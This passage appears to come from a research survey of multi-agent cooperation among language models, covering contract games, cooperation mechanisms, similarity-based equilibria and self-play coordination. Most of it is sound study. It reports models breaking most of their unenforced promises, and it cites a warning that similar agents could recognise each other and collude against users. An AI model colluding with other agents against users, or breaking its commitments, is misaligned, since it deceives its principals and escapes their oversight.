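| Natural-language coverage | 0.75 | 57% | 9% | 33% |
| Points transfer | 0.78 | 62% | 10% | 30% |

Only coded contracts raised the joint reward noticeably. The models still broke almost the same share of the promises that no program enforced, but they needed fewer of these promises. Games with coded contracts had 38% fewer Pay-for-Partner arrangements. The clearest example is Qwen-3-30B, whose joint reward rose from 0.52 to 0.82 although it still broke 94% of its unenforced promises.

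GPT-4.1 and the two Qwen models account for nearly all of the improvement. The other three models already had joint rewards of 0.84 or more, and coded contracts changed those by no more than 0.02. Enforcement can make up for a lack of trust, so it adds little where copies already cooperate.

#### Why the natural-language contracts did worse

On the mutually dependent boards, both players finished in 61% of games without a contract. Coded coverage raised this to 79%, but natural-language coverage lowered it to 46%, even though it bound the copies to help each other.

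Mistakes by the judge don't seem to be the cause. Wyse and colleagues checked 1,155 moves that the judge had approved under natural-language contracts and found three errors. In all three, it had confused a square with a nearby one. But this check can't show how often the judge wrongly refused a move.

They attribute this to the models relying too heavily on the contract. Both versions of the coverage contract covered about 2.6 squares per game, or 1.3 per player, but each player needed two, so the players had to arrange the rest through ordinary promises. They proposed an average of 3.0 such arrangements per game and accepted 1.4 under coded contracts, but proposed only 1.4 and accepted 0.7 under natural-language contracts. When models declined to trade, they cited the existing contract as a justification in their reasoning 94% of the time under natural-language contracts and 74% under coded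 ones.

This fits the data, but the stated reasons may not be the real ones. A structured list could also make missing squares easier to notice. An experimenter could test this by giving players who have a natural-language contract a list of the squares it doesn't cover.

Wyse and colleagues also give average scores per player for three of the models on these boards, where full cooperation earns each player 70 points.

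| Model | No contract | Coded coverage | Natural-language coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku-4.5 | 70.0 | 65.0 | 39.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.9 | 63.5 | 46.8 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 5.8 | 50.0 | 42.5 |

Natural-language contracts had opposite effects on different models, which the average doesn't show. They greatly helped Qwen-3-30B, whose copies could hardly cooperate without enforcement, but seriously harmed Haiku-4.5, whose copies had been getting perfect scores with promises alone.

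#### Who gained on the asymmetric boards

Coded coverage mainly helped Blue, the weaker player, whose average reward on the asymmetric boards was 68% higher than without a contract. Red's average reward did not change significantly. Red could have demanded better terms in return for its help, but in 49% of these contracts each player agreed to cover the same number of squares. As with ordinary promises, Red can gain only by working out the terms and a new route together, and Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models failed to do so.

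Points contracts remove that difficulty, since Red can ask for points directly. The copies then bargained much harder. In one negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, Red opened by asking for all 20 of Blue's finishing points, Blue offered 5, and they settled on 18 for Red and none for Blue. Speaking first probably helps Red, since it also secured about 60% of the points on boards where the two players were equally strong. Seeing the partner's position and chips helps too. When both players could see them, GPT-4.1's Red negotiated an average net gain of 12.9 points, compared with 5.1 when they couldn't.

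Yet these good terms rarely led to good results. Red loses 5 points for each of Blue's moves it pays for, so a net transfer of 12.9 would more than cover two. GPT-4.1's copies signed a points contract in every game but never both beat their baselines, and their joint reward rose only from 0.72 to 0.73. The contract gave Red a reason to help, but the players still had to arrange the help through Pay-for-Partner, which they seem to have failed to do.

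### Four ways to support cooperation

Contracts are only one method of making cooperation more rewarding. In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues compared four such methods, with six models playing in every possible combination rather than only against copies. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash in two versions, with and without reasoning. The researchers prompted each model to maximise its own points.

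Two of the four games were the prisoner's dilemma and the three-player public goods game described earlier. In the third, the *traveler's dilemma*, each player names a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players earn that number. If they differ, the player who named the lower number earns that number plus 2, and the other earns the lower number minus 2. Two players who both say 5 earn 5 each, but a player who says 4 against a 5 earns 6. Each player therefore has a reason to undercut the other, all the way down to 2.

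The fourth, the *trust game*, is a compact version of the hold-up problem, except that both players choose at the same time. An investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, whose business multiplies it, and the partner decides whether to share the proceeds. If both cooperate, they earn 10 each. If the investor entrusts the money and the partner keeps everything, the investor gets 0 and the partner gets 20. If neither cooperates, they earn 4 each.

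When the models played these games once, without further support, the recent ones defected almost every time, whether or not they used reasoning. Only GPT-4o, a 2024 model, often cooperated. It did so about half the time, though only about 20% of the time in the public goods game.

Tewolde and colleagues then added one *cooperation mechanism* at a time. They use the term for a change to the rules that makes cooperation worthwhile for selfish players. (Telling players how similar they are is another candidate, which they left for later work.)

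- *Repetition.* The same players meet again and again, with an 80% chance of another round each time, and see what happened in the last three rounds.
- *Reputation.* Players get new partners every round and see their recent history. One version shows only the partner's own games, while a fuller version also shows the earlier games of the partner's partners, and so on.
- *Mediation.* Players can let a mediator choose for them. The mediator announces in advance what it will do, depending on how many players delegate.
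- *Contracts.* Players can agree to pay each other according to the actions they take. The contract applies only if everyone signs, and the game then enforces it.

For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a design, the players voted on the proposals, and the winner became available in the game.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how these can work. Suppose a mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, but defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone. If one player delegates, the other gets 2 points for delegating too and 1 for defecting independently, so it has no reason to hold out. A contract can do even more. Suppose each player who cooperates receives 2 points from the other. The payoffs become:

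| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Player defects | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Under the contract, a player earns 2 points for cooperating and 1 for defecting, whatever its partner does. This makes cooperation the dominant choice without adding any points to the game.

#### What the theorem guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues prove that if a game has an equilibrium and another outcome that every player prefers to it, each of the four mechanisms lets the players reach the payoffs of that better outcome in equilibrium. Repetition and the fuller version of reputation need a high enough chance of another round. The new equilibrium is also *subgame perfect*, meaning that no player would want to change its strategy at any later point in the game, even after somebody has deviated. This rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out. The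 guarantee is weaker for the simpler reputation system and for histories that cover only a few rounds, as in the experiments. A cooperative Nash equilibrium still exists in those cases, but it may rest on such threats.

The proofs use the same idea as the GRIM strategy from the first section. Everyone follows the cooperative plan, and if anyone departs from it, everyone falls back on the original equilibrium.

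The theorem guarantees that a good equilibrium exists, but not that players will reach it. Universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms, not only under repetition. For example, a contract never takes effect if the partner won't sign it, so a player loses nothing by refusing too. Experiments are needed to find out whether a group of models reaches the good equilibrium or stays in the bad one.

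#### What the models did

The table puts every game on the same scale, where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The averages are from Tewolde and colleagues, and the figures for individual games follow from the payoffs they report.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
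| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Reputation, fuller history | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Reputation, partner's own games | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Mechanisms with similar theoretical guarantees had very different results. Tewolde suggests that "strategic legibility" may explain why some worked better than others. A contract spells out the new incentives, and a mediator reduces the decision to whether to delegate, but a reputation system requires each model to interpret a history and predict what an unfamiliar player will do.

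The same idea may explain why contracts worked so well in CoopEval, while points contracts barely helped in CT-Bench. A signed contract in CoopEval changes the payoffs of a single choice between a few listed actions. In CT-Bench, a player who has signed still has to plan a route, arrange payments and keep promises over many turns. The two studies also used mostly different models, so this comparison is only suggestive.

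Tewolde and colleagues found that one well-designed proposal was often enough to get everyone cooperating, so in a mixed group, a model that writes poor contracts could benefit from a stronger partner's contract. Two copies of that model lack this advantage because both write poor contracts.

#### Letting the successful models spread

The averages above give every model an equal share of the population. In practice, people would probably stop using agents that earn little and copy those that earn a lot. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with *replicator dynamics*, a method from evolutionary game theory. Each model starts with one sixth of the population. At every step, the simulation works out each model's average payoff against the current population and updates its share:

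new share ∝ old share × e^(0.1 × payoff)

It then rescales the shares to add up to 1 and repeats this 1,000 times. This changes the mix but not the models themselves, which never learn.

Without a mechanism, the average fell from 0.07 to 0.02, because defectors exploited GPT-4o until it almost disappeared. With a mechanism, selection raised the average instead, to 0.99 under repetition and to 1.00 under either mediation or contracts. The researchers did not run the simulation for reputation, where a model's payoff depends on a whole changing group rather than a fixed set of opponents.

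This is good evidence that cooperation can survive selection for selfish success, at least among these six models. However, the simulation never introduces a new model built to exploit the others. The final scores also come from a less varied population than the initial ones. In one run of the public goods game with contracts, three of the six models were outcompeted, including Qwen3-30B, which had started in second place. As models are eliminated, the remaining ones meet their own copies more often, so a near-perfect final score partly reflects how well the winners cooperate with their copies.

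### When the partner changes every round

Of the three most successful mechanisms, only repetition needs no mediator or enforcement, but it depends on meeting the same partner again. Tewolde and colleagues report that cooperation deteriorated drastically when partners changed every round. The average fell from 0.59 under repetition to 0.32 with the simpler reputation system and 0.23 with the fuller one. It fell in all four games, even though the models could see how each new partner had behaved.

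A player who defects against a fixed partner faces retaliation from that partner in later rounds. When partners change, another player has to do the punishing, and must work out whether an earlier defection was selfish or was itself a punishment. A few defectors can also leave defections in the histories of the players who meet them.

The models handled reputation badly. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner who had defected in the previous round, which is a reasonable punishment. But they also cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no history, so they did not reward a good record. They expressed uncertainty about other players' intentions in 58% of their reasoning under reputation, far more than under any other mechanism.

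The lower score for the fuller history suggests that more information made results worse. In further tests on the prisoner's dilemma, the reputation systems tended to work better when models saw fewer past rounds. They also tended to work better when another round was less likely. The theory predicts the opposite, since a shorter future gives a player less reason to protect its reputation. Repetition was not sensitive to either setting.

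A model that cooperates over many rounds with its own copy may therefore be responding to a partner who can reciprocate, and may not treat a series of strangers the same way. How much less it would cooperate with strangers probably depends on the design of the reputation system. Tewolde points out that CoopEval's reputation systems showed models the histories but gave them no way to agree on what counts as good behaviour. A system with a shared rule, such as one under which punishing a defector doesn't count as bad behaviour, might sustain considerably more cooperation.

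## How believing the partner is a copy changes the choice

A player that believes its partner is a copy of itself may have a reason to cooperate even without repetition, mediation or contracts, which change what it can expect in return. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns one point more than cooperating, whatever the partner does. But if two players are certain to choose alike, either both cooperate and earn 2 points each, or both defect and earn 1 each. Philosophers have disagreed since the 1970s about whether this is a good reason to cooperate. Language models also give different answers, so the result of a self-play test can depend on whether the models know they are playing against copies of themselves.

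### The argument for cooperating

In *Sanity and Survival*, Hofstadter (1985) describes how he put the question to twenty friends. Each friend sent him one letter, C to cooperate or D to defect, which counted as a move against each of the other nineteen. In each pairing, two cooperators earned $3 each and two defectors earned $1 each, while a defector paired with a cooperator earned $5 and the cooperator earned nothing. Each friend would have earned $57 if all had cooperated and $19 if all had defected. Fourteen friends defected and earned $43 each, and the six who cooperated earned $15 each. One of the defectors was Robert Axelrod, whose tournaments had shown how well cooperative programs can do when the game is repeated.

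Hofstadter, an AI researcher, thought the defectors had reasoned badly. All twenty players faced the same problem, and he meant them to solve it by reason alone. He argued that if the problem has a rational answer, it is the same for everyone, just as two schoolchildren in different states who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39. So either all rational players cooperate or all of them defect. Each player gets $57 if everyone cooperates and $19 if everyone defects, so he concluded that the rational choice is to cooperate. Hofstadter called players *superrational* if they reason this way and count on the others to do the same.

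One of the friends, Scott Buresh, came close to this argument. He assumed that the others would think as he did, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, and estimated that six or seven people would cooperate. Then he calculated that defecting against such a group would pay him about three times as much as cooperating, so he defected. Hofstadter complained that Buresh used his own mind to predict the others but left this final calculation out of the prediction.

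The first section gave a player's payoff as 1 + 2*q* − *p*, where *p* is its own probability of cooperating and *q* is its partner's. A player who treats *q* as fixed should set *p* to zero. A superrational player assumes that *q* will equal *p*, which makes the payoff 1 + *p*, so it should cooperate for certain.

Hofstadter worked from examples and, according to LessWrong's entry on superrationality, never published a full theory. Fourny (2017) later studied a formal version of superrationality for symmetric games, in which the players' positions are interchangeable. He showed that superrational play in these games is always individually rational, meaning that no player gets less than it could have guaranteed itself.

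### The reply that one choice doesn't cause the other

Another of the friends, Sidney Nagel, lost sleep over the problem and wanted to cooperate, but couldn't justify it. He reasoned that his choice would not affect anybody else's, so he could treat the others' choices as fixed, and then defecting was best.

The philosopher David Lewis defended the same conclusion in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) by comparing the prisoner's dilemma with Newcomb's problem. In that puzzle, a player can take or leave $1,000 in a transparent box and also receives an opaque box, which contains $1 million if a predictor expected the player to leave the thousand, and nothing otherwise. Lewis pointed out that one way to predict what people will do is to put a replica of them in the same situation and see what it does. A fellow prisoner is already such a replica, though perhaps a poor one. Lewis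 therefore rewrote the prisoner's dilemma with the same prizes. Each prisoner may take $1,000, and receives $1 million if and only if the other prisoner leaves the thousand. For either prisoner, this is Newcomb's problem with the partner as the predictor.

Two theories of rational choice lead to different decisions here. *Evidential decision theory* rates an action by the results a player should expect if it learns it has chosen that action. Leaving the thousand is good evidence that a like-minded partner will leave it too, so under this theory a player should leave it if the partner is similar enough. *Causal decision theory* rates an action only by what it causes. A player cannot change the partner's choice, and taking the thousand leaves the player $1,000 richer whatever the partner does, so under this theory the player should take it. Lewis accepted the causal view and thought it rational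 to take the money even if the partners were certain to decide alike.

Hofstadter answered this objection. Suppose the other players' answers to 507 divided by 13 are in sealed envelopes, and a player corrects her own answer from 49 to 39. Her correction doesn't change what is in the envelopes, but she should now expect that the others wrote 39 too. In the same way, a player who finds a convincing argument for cooperating should conclude that the others have found it too.

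A causal decision theorist can agree with all of that and still defect. Learning that the partner has probably cooperated is good news, but the player would still have earned more by defecting. The dispute is about whether to compare the results a player should expect after each action or to compare the actions while holding the partner's choice fixed. Leslie (1991) argued that Lewis had underrated his own observations about replicas. In his example, a person with a perfect double in another half of the universe can be sure that the double will throw a stone if he throws one himself. Leslie called this "quasi-causing" and held that it guarantees results just as well as real causing does.

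Two copies of a language model are far better replicas of each other than two prisoners are, though still not perfect ones. Lewis calculated how good a replica has to be before the two theories conflict. With his prizes, a player only needs to be more than 50.05% confident that the partner will choose the same way. The running example requires more confidence because a player gives up more by cooperating, relative to the gain from the partner's cooperation. If the partner makes the same choice with probability *x*, cooperating earns 2*x* on average and defecting earns *x* + 3(1 − *x*), or 3 − 2*x*. Cooperating is better when *x* is above 75%.

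### Players that can inspect each other

The two theories stop conflicting if the partner can see how a player decides and respond to it. For example, two people might each submit a program to play for them, and each program can read the other's code before it moves. If both submit the same program, which cooperates with an identical program and defects against any other, each person earns 2 points. If one person switches to a different program, the other program defects, and the person who switched earns at most 1. Game theorists call a stable pair of programs like this a *program equilibrium*. A causal decision theorist has no objection to it, because changing one's own program causes the other program to act differently.

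In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) list several obstacles to using full transparency in practice. Real agents rarely see each other's complete code. Games with full transparency also have a great many equilibria, some worse for the players than those of the original game. And a neural network would need to take as input another network at least as large as itself, whereas modern networks are usually far larger than their inputs.

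They therefore replace the code with a single number, visible to both players, that measures how different their policies are. A simple policy cooperates if the number is at or below some threshold and defects otherwise. In one of their examples, the number is the gap between the two players' thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. If both players set their threshold at 1, the gap is zero and the number never exceeds 1, so both always cooperate.

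A player gains nothing by lowering its threshold from 1 to 0.75. The gap between the two players' thresholds becomes 0.25, so this player cooperates only when the noise is 0.5 or less, which is half the time. But the partner sees the gap too, and its own rate of cooperation falls to 75%. At the running payoffs, the player who lowered its threshold earns 1 + 2(0.75) − 0.5 = 2 points, the same as before. If the partner's cooperation were worth 3 points instead of 2, lowering the threshold would reduce the player's earnings from 3 points to 2.75.

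Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a single number measuring how different two players are can support every cooperative outcome that full access to each other's code can, provided that it measures difference in a suitable way. But even with this number, two randomly initialized neural networks that each learned the best response to the other generally ended up defecting. Networks reached partial cooperation if they were first trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against randomly generated policies.

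### When likeness makes cooperation stable

Most language models in a one-shot game can neither read their partner's parameters nor react to its policy. They may still know that the partner resembles them. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, define an equilibrium for players who reason from likeness alone. Take a symmetric game in which both players use some strategy *s*, and let *b* be the probability that if one player switches to another strategy, the partner makes the same switch. The pair is in a *similarity equilibrium* if no alternative *s′* earns more than *s* once each player allows for this:

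payoff of *s* against *s* ≥ (1 − *b*) × (payoff of *s′* against *s*) + *b* × (payoff of *s′* against *s′*)

In the running example there are two cases to check.

| Both players now | Payoff now | Expected payoff from switching | Stable when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 3(1 − *b*) + 1*b* = 3 − 2*b* | *b* is ½ or more |
| Defect | 1 | 0(1 − *b*) + 2*b* = 2*b* | *b* is ½ or less |

Below ½, mutual defection is the only similarity equilibrium, and above ½, mutual cooperation is. At exactly ½, a player is indifferent.

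The definition connects two familiar ideas. When *b* is 0, the partner never follows a switch, so the condition is the same as for a Nash equilibrium. When *b* is 1, the partner always follows, so a strategy is stable only if no other strategy would do better when both players use it. Exact copies who reason this way must therefore reach the best outcome available to players who act alike. (That is no help in games where copies need to act differently, such as chicken.)

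The switching point is the number of points a player gives up by cooperating divided by the number the partner gains. In the running example, the player gives up 1 point and the partner gains 2, which gives the ½ in the table. If the partner gained 5 points, the switching point would be 1/5. The ½ is consistent with the 75% that Lewis's method gives for the same payoffs, because the ½ is how often the partner follows a switch and the 75% is how often the two players make the same choice. A partner who isn't following can still make the same choice. For example, a partner who follows half the time and otherwise defects matches a cooperator 50% of the time and a defector 100% of the time, which averages 75%.

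Some games have no similarity equilibrium for certain values of *b*. The four-number traveler's dilemma from the previous section, for example, has none when *b* is between 0.4 and 0.5. Kundu and colleagues offer the definition as a description of how language models behave. They don't claim that an ideally rational player would reason this way, since a causal decision theorist would defect at any value of *b*.

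### What nine models did with a similarity score

To test the description, Kundu and colleagues gave nine models the one-shot prisoner's dilemma with the running payoffs and told each to maximise its own points. They also gave each model a *similarity score*, a measure of how alike its decisions and its partner's are. The prompt explained that the score concerned how the two agents reason about the same strategic problem, that each was still pursuing its own points, and that the partner saw the same information. An earlier prompt had given only a percentage by which the model resembled its opponent, and the models had interpreted it in at least three incompatible ways. The scores ran from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and each model made ten decisions at each score.

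When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time, which matches what Tewolde and colleagues found for recent models in one-shot dilemmas. When given a similarity score, six of the nine models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. These were Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B, and all six reached full cooperation at a score between 60% and 80%.

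The other three models behaved differently. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every similarity score, including 100%. GPT-4o chose more or less at random and cooperated only slightly more often as the score rose. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in seven of its ten decisions at 80% but in none at 90% or 100%.

Much of this variety may come from how a model interprets the score. The next table shows the calculations for three interpretations that appear in the models' written reasoning, where *X* is the score as a fraction and *q* is the chance that an independent partner cooperates.

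| Interpretation of the score | Cooperating earns | Defecting earns | Better to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner copies the choice with probability *X* and otherwise defects | 2*X* | 1 | Above 50% |
| The partner makes the same choice with probability *X* and otherwise the opposite one | 2*X* | 3 − 2*X* | Above 75% |
| The partner decides independently, whatever the score | 2*q* | 1 + 2*q* | Never |

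Kundu and colleagues found the first interpretation most often. Qwen 3.5 27B used it to derive the 50% threshold and defected at a score of 40%. In one decision at 80%, Claude Haiku 4.5 compared 1.6 points for cooperating with 1.4 for defecting, the figures from the second interpretation. Kimi K2.6 noticed at 50% that the two actions were worth the same. It cooperated in one sample and defected in another.

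GPT 5.4 mini's reasoning at 100% resembles Scott Buresh's. It worked out that defecting was dominant, noted that both players reason the same way, and concluded that both would defect. Claude Haiku 4.5 argued similarly in a decision at 100%. Both models accepted that the partner would choose as they did, but they settled on their own choice first and used this only to predict the partner's. If a model reasons in this order, more evidence that it faces a copy won't make it cooperate, and may even make it more confident that its partner will defect.

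The cooperation seems to have been mostly selfish. Another language model sorted the written justifications into 17 categories, and personal gain was important for every model, while the group's total payoff rarely appeared. Superrational reasoning became more common as the score rose and reached 96% of the traces in some cases. A written justification isn't necessarily the cause of a choice, as with o3's talk of leverage, but the models also responded to the payoffs roughly as a selfish calculation would predict. When mutual cooperation paid 5 or 10 points instead of 2, which lowers the theoretical threshold to 20% or 10%, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma already cooperated almost every time at scores between 10% and 30%. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same number, which doesn't change the threshold, made no real difference. Gemini also switched more sharply, at about 50%, when it had more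 room to reason.

Some models cooperated less when the prompt described how different the partner was rather than how similar, even though 30% different means the same as 70% similar. With the difference wording, Gemma cooperated only at 0% difference, and Claude Haiku never cooperated. The wording hardly changed how often Gemini and GPT 5.4 mini cooperated.

A larger group made cooperation harder too. In the three-player public goods game, a player who contributes loses half a point after getting its own share back, and gains half a point for each partner who does the same. It breaks even when one partner follows and comes out half a point ahead when both do, so contributing is better on average at any similarity above 50%, the same theoretical threshold as before. Yet DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, Claude Haiku never contributed, and only Gemini contributed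 at high rates, from similarity scores of 60% upwards. Kundu and colleagues point out that at 50% similarity, both partners will follow only a quarter of the time. The models may have seen it that way, although a player doesn't need both partners to follow every time to gain on average.

In stag hunt, most models cooperated when they weren't given a similarity score, and low scores made them cooperate less. Claude Haiku hunted the stag less often at any score below 80% than when the prompt didn't mention similarity. So telling a model that its partner is different can make it trust the partner less.

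### Similarity scores with nothing behind them

A similarity score is a reason to cooperate only if it helps predict how the partner will act in the game. To test whether models check this, Kundu and colleagues told them where the score supposedly came from. The sources included moral dilemmas, a personality test, expert-level exam questions and a questionnaire about career interests. One source was pure noise. An external process had flipped a coin a hundred times for each agent, and the score was the share of flips that matched.

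The source made little difference to how often the models cooperated, although the prompt urged them to consider its relevance. Gemini and Claude Haiku cooperated more as the coin-toss score rose. Of the five models in this test, only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised the random sources as meaningless, and even they cooperated in about 25% and 67% of decisions at a score of 100%. Claude Haiku's collapse in cooperation at high scores disappeared once the prompt named a source, and it then cooperated more steadily as the score rose. Its strange behaviour in the main experiment may therefore reflect that one prompt more than a stable attitude to copies.

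Models are also poor at judging how similar they are to other models. In another experiment, Kundu and colleagues showed each model another model's answers and explanations on a benchmark, but not its own, and asked it to rate how similar the two models were. Most of the ratings were high, and so were most of the scores calculated from how often the two models' answers agreed. On the hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam, however, the answers agreed much less often, but the ratings stayed high.

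This difference affected how the models played. The researchers fed the scores back to the models and had every pair play the prisoner's dilemma, where average payoffs run from 1 point if every model defects to 2 if every model cooperates. Pairs given the calculated scores from the exam averaged 1.02 points, so almost every model defected. Pairs given the models' own ratings averaged 1.62. For the moral dilemmas, where the calculated scores were also high, pairs averaged about 1.73 with either method.

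The exam ratings may not have been wrong. Two models can approach a problem in the same way and make different mistakes, which the agreement rate counts as a difference. But the ratings dropped when the models saw only each other's answers, without the explanations, which suggests that a familiar style of reasoning makes another model's decisions seem more similar than they are. A model that cooperates on the basis of apparent similarity is easy to exploit, since anyone could imitate the style or invent a score. Kundu and colleagues also warn that agents that recognise their similarity could use it to collude against users.

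### Telling a model that it is playing itself

A prompt can also suggest similarity by naming the partner, without giving a number. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested this in a repeated public goods game. In each of 20 rounds, two players received 10 points each and chose how many to put into a common pot. The game multiplied the pot by 1.6 and split it equally, so for each point a player contributed, it lost 0.2 points and its partner gained 0.8.

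In one condition, the researchers told each model that it was playing another AI agent. In the other, they named the partner as the same model, so GPT-4o was told it was playing GPT-4o. This was false in the first two experiments, where GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3-235B. The label let the researchers change a model's belief about its partner without changing which model it played. Each model also had an instruction to prioritise collective welfare, an instruction to prioritise its own payoff, or neither. Each combination ran for 100 games.

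The prompts in the first experiment repeated the partner's name in every round and called for reasoning before each contribution. The second experiment used reworded prompts that mentioned the name only once and didn't call for reasoning. The table shows how many more points per round a model contributed when it believed it was playing itself, for pairs in which both players had the same instruction.

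| Model | Collective, name repeated | Collective, name once | Neutral, name repeated | Neutral, name once | Selfish, name repeated | Selfish, name once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.2 | +3.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.4 | +0.2 | −0.2 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | −2.8 | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.4 | +2.6 | −0.6 |

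When the prompt repeated the name, selfish models gave two to three points more to a supposed copy, and models with the collective instruction gave less. Every model except Llama 4 already showed a difference of two or three points in the first round, before either player had seen the other act, though part of the gap could have built up later as the players reacted to each other.

Similarity reasoning could explain why the selfish models gave more. With these payoffs, contributing in a single round raises a player's expected payoff if the partner is more than 25% likely to follow. But similarity reasoning can't explain why models with the collective instruction gave less. Each point in the pot raises the group's total by 0.6 whoever the partner is, so a player who cares about the total should contribute everything in both conditions. Long and Teplica suggest that these models became wary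 of defection because they knew what their partner was capable of, but the models seldom wrote about playing themselves, so there is little direct evidence for this.

The repeated reminders may be part of the explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes commented on them, and in one game it counted seven and took them as a sign that the game was competitive. In the second experiment, the differences shrank and the pattern for selfish models no longer held. The largest difference across all combinations of instructions fell from 4.2 points to 1.3. Three things differed between the experiments, so it isn't clear which caused these changes.

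A third experiment used real copies, with four instances of one model playing together under the same instruction for 50 games in each condition. With the collective instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 now contributed up to 2.5 points more when told that the others were copies, and Llama 4 up to 1.5 more. With the selfish instruction, Qwen3 also contributed up to 2.5 points more, but Llama 4 stopped contributing earlier. GPT-4o's contributions didn't change significantly under any instruction. Of the 12 comparisons, 7 were statistically significant. Naming the partner as a copy can change what a model does, but the size and direction of the change differed between set-ups.

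### Shared identity or shared reasoning

A player may cooperate with a copy because it has the same name or because it probably reasons in the same way. A copy with a different instruction may choose differently, while a model from another company may reach the same conclusion. Cuhel, Za and Panos separated the two explanations in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, a study of seven models and more than 200,000 decisions. They found that players cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices matched their own as with a copy whose choices matched. The apparent favouritism towards copies was a response to the expected match between the two players' decisions.

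This fits the prisoner's dilemma results better than the idea that models are loyal to their own kind. It also implies that a self-play prompt can affect the outcome without saying who the partner is. For example, telling a model that both players are rational might suggest that they will think alike. Cuhel and colleagues found that the same instructions about rationality had opposite effects on different model families.

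Models can also work out that their partner is similar without being told. In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) report that agents built on foundation models consistently settled into stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas when they planned ahead as well as they could. The researchers attribute this to the agents predicting their own future actions the same way they predict everything else. An agent that is unsure how it will decide can treat its own deliberation as evidence about its partner. If the partner has behaved similarly so far, the agent's own leaning towards cooperation suggests that the partner will lean the same way. Meulemans and colleagues call the resulting stable outcome an *embedded equilibrium*.

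Kundu and colleagues report that the agents' evidence of similarity was a record of past play, showing either all their games with each other or how both had played against the same computer-controlled characters. Agents who have played each other may cooperate because they expect reciprocity rather than because they are similar. Records of play against the same characters isolate similarity better, because they show how alike two agents are without either having rewarded or punished the other.

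Newer models may be more inclined to reason like this. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models tended to view evidential decision theory more favourably. If that trend continues, a model's beliefs about its partner will matter more and more.

A model's score in self-play tests therefore depends partly on whether it believes it faces a copy. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two copies of either DeepSeek V4 Pro or GPT 5.4 mini would earn about 1 point each if the prompt didn't mention similarity, and the models would look equally uncooperative. If the prompt included one more sentence saying that the partner is 100% similar, DeepSeek's copies would earn 2 points each and GPT's would still earn 1. Neither result is a model's true level of cooperation, so a study that reports one of them should also report what the prompt said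 about the partner.

A model may form a belief about who its partner is even when the prompt doesn't say, particularly in games with conversation. In CT-Bench's contract games, for example, each copy sees a good deal of the other's writing. Models rate others as more similar after reading their explanations, so the copies might begin to suspect during the negotiation that they are alike. An experimenter could look for this suspicion in the models' written reasoning, or ask them after the game who they thought they had been playing.

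A stronger test would vary the partner and the description separately, using false labels like Long and Teplica's. Each model would play both a copy and a different model, and the prompt would describe each partner as a copy in some games and as a different model in others. If cooperation depended on the description, the model would be responding to what it believed about its partner. If it depended on the actual partner, the cause would be how the two models played together. Such tests may become harder to run because, as Kundu and colleagues note, models that learn about these manipulations may stop believing the prompt.

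## Coordination between copies: dividing roles and forming conventions

Two players can both want to cooperate and still fail because their actions don't fit together. In stag hunt they have to do the same thing, while in chicken exactly one of them has to swerve. Copies of one model tend to make the same choice, which helps when they need to match and hurts when they need to differ. Copies that learned to play together may also rely on signals that no other partner understands. A model's self-play score can therefore be higher or lower than its score with other partners.

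### When copies need to differ

Suppose two robots have to search rooms A and B, and they waste their time if both search the same room. They can't communicate. Both run the same model with the same prompt, and the model chooses room A with probability *p*. The robots end up in different rooms with probability

*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

This reaches its maximum of ½ when *p* is ½. If the robots run different models that choose A with probabilities *p* and *q*, the formula becomes *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*), which can reach 1.

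| First robot chooses A | Second robot chooses A | They search different rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 90% | 90% | 18% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 10% | 82% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

A model that always chooses role A fails every time in self-play, as does a model that always chooses role B, but the two succeed every time when paired with each other. An experimenter who tested each model only against its copy would conclude that neither can divide a task.

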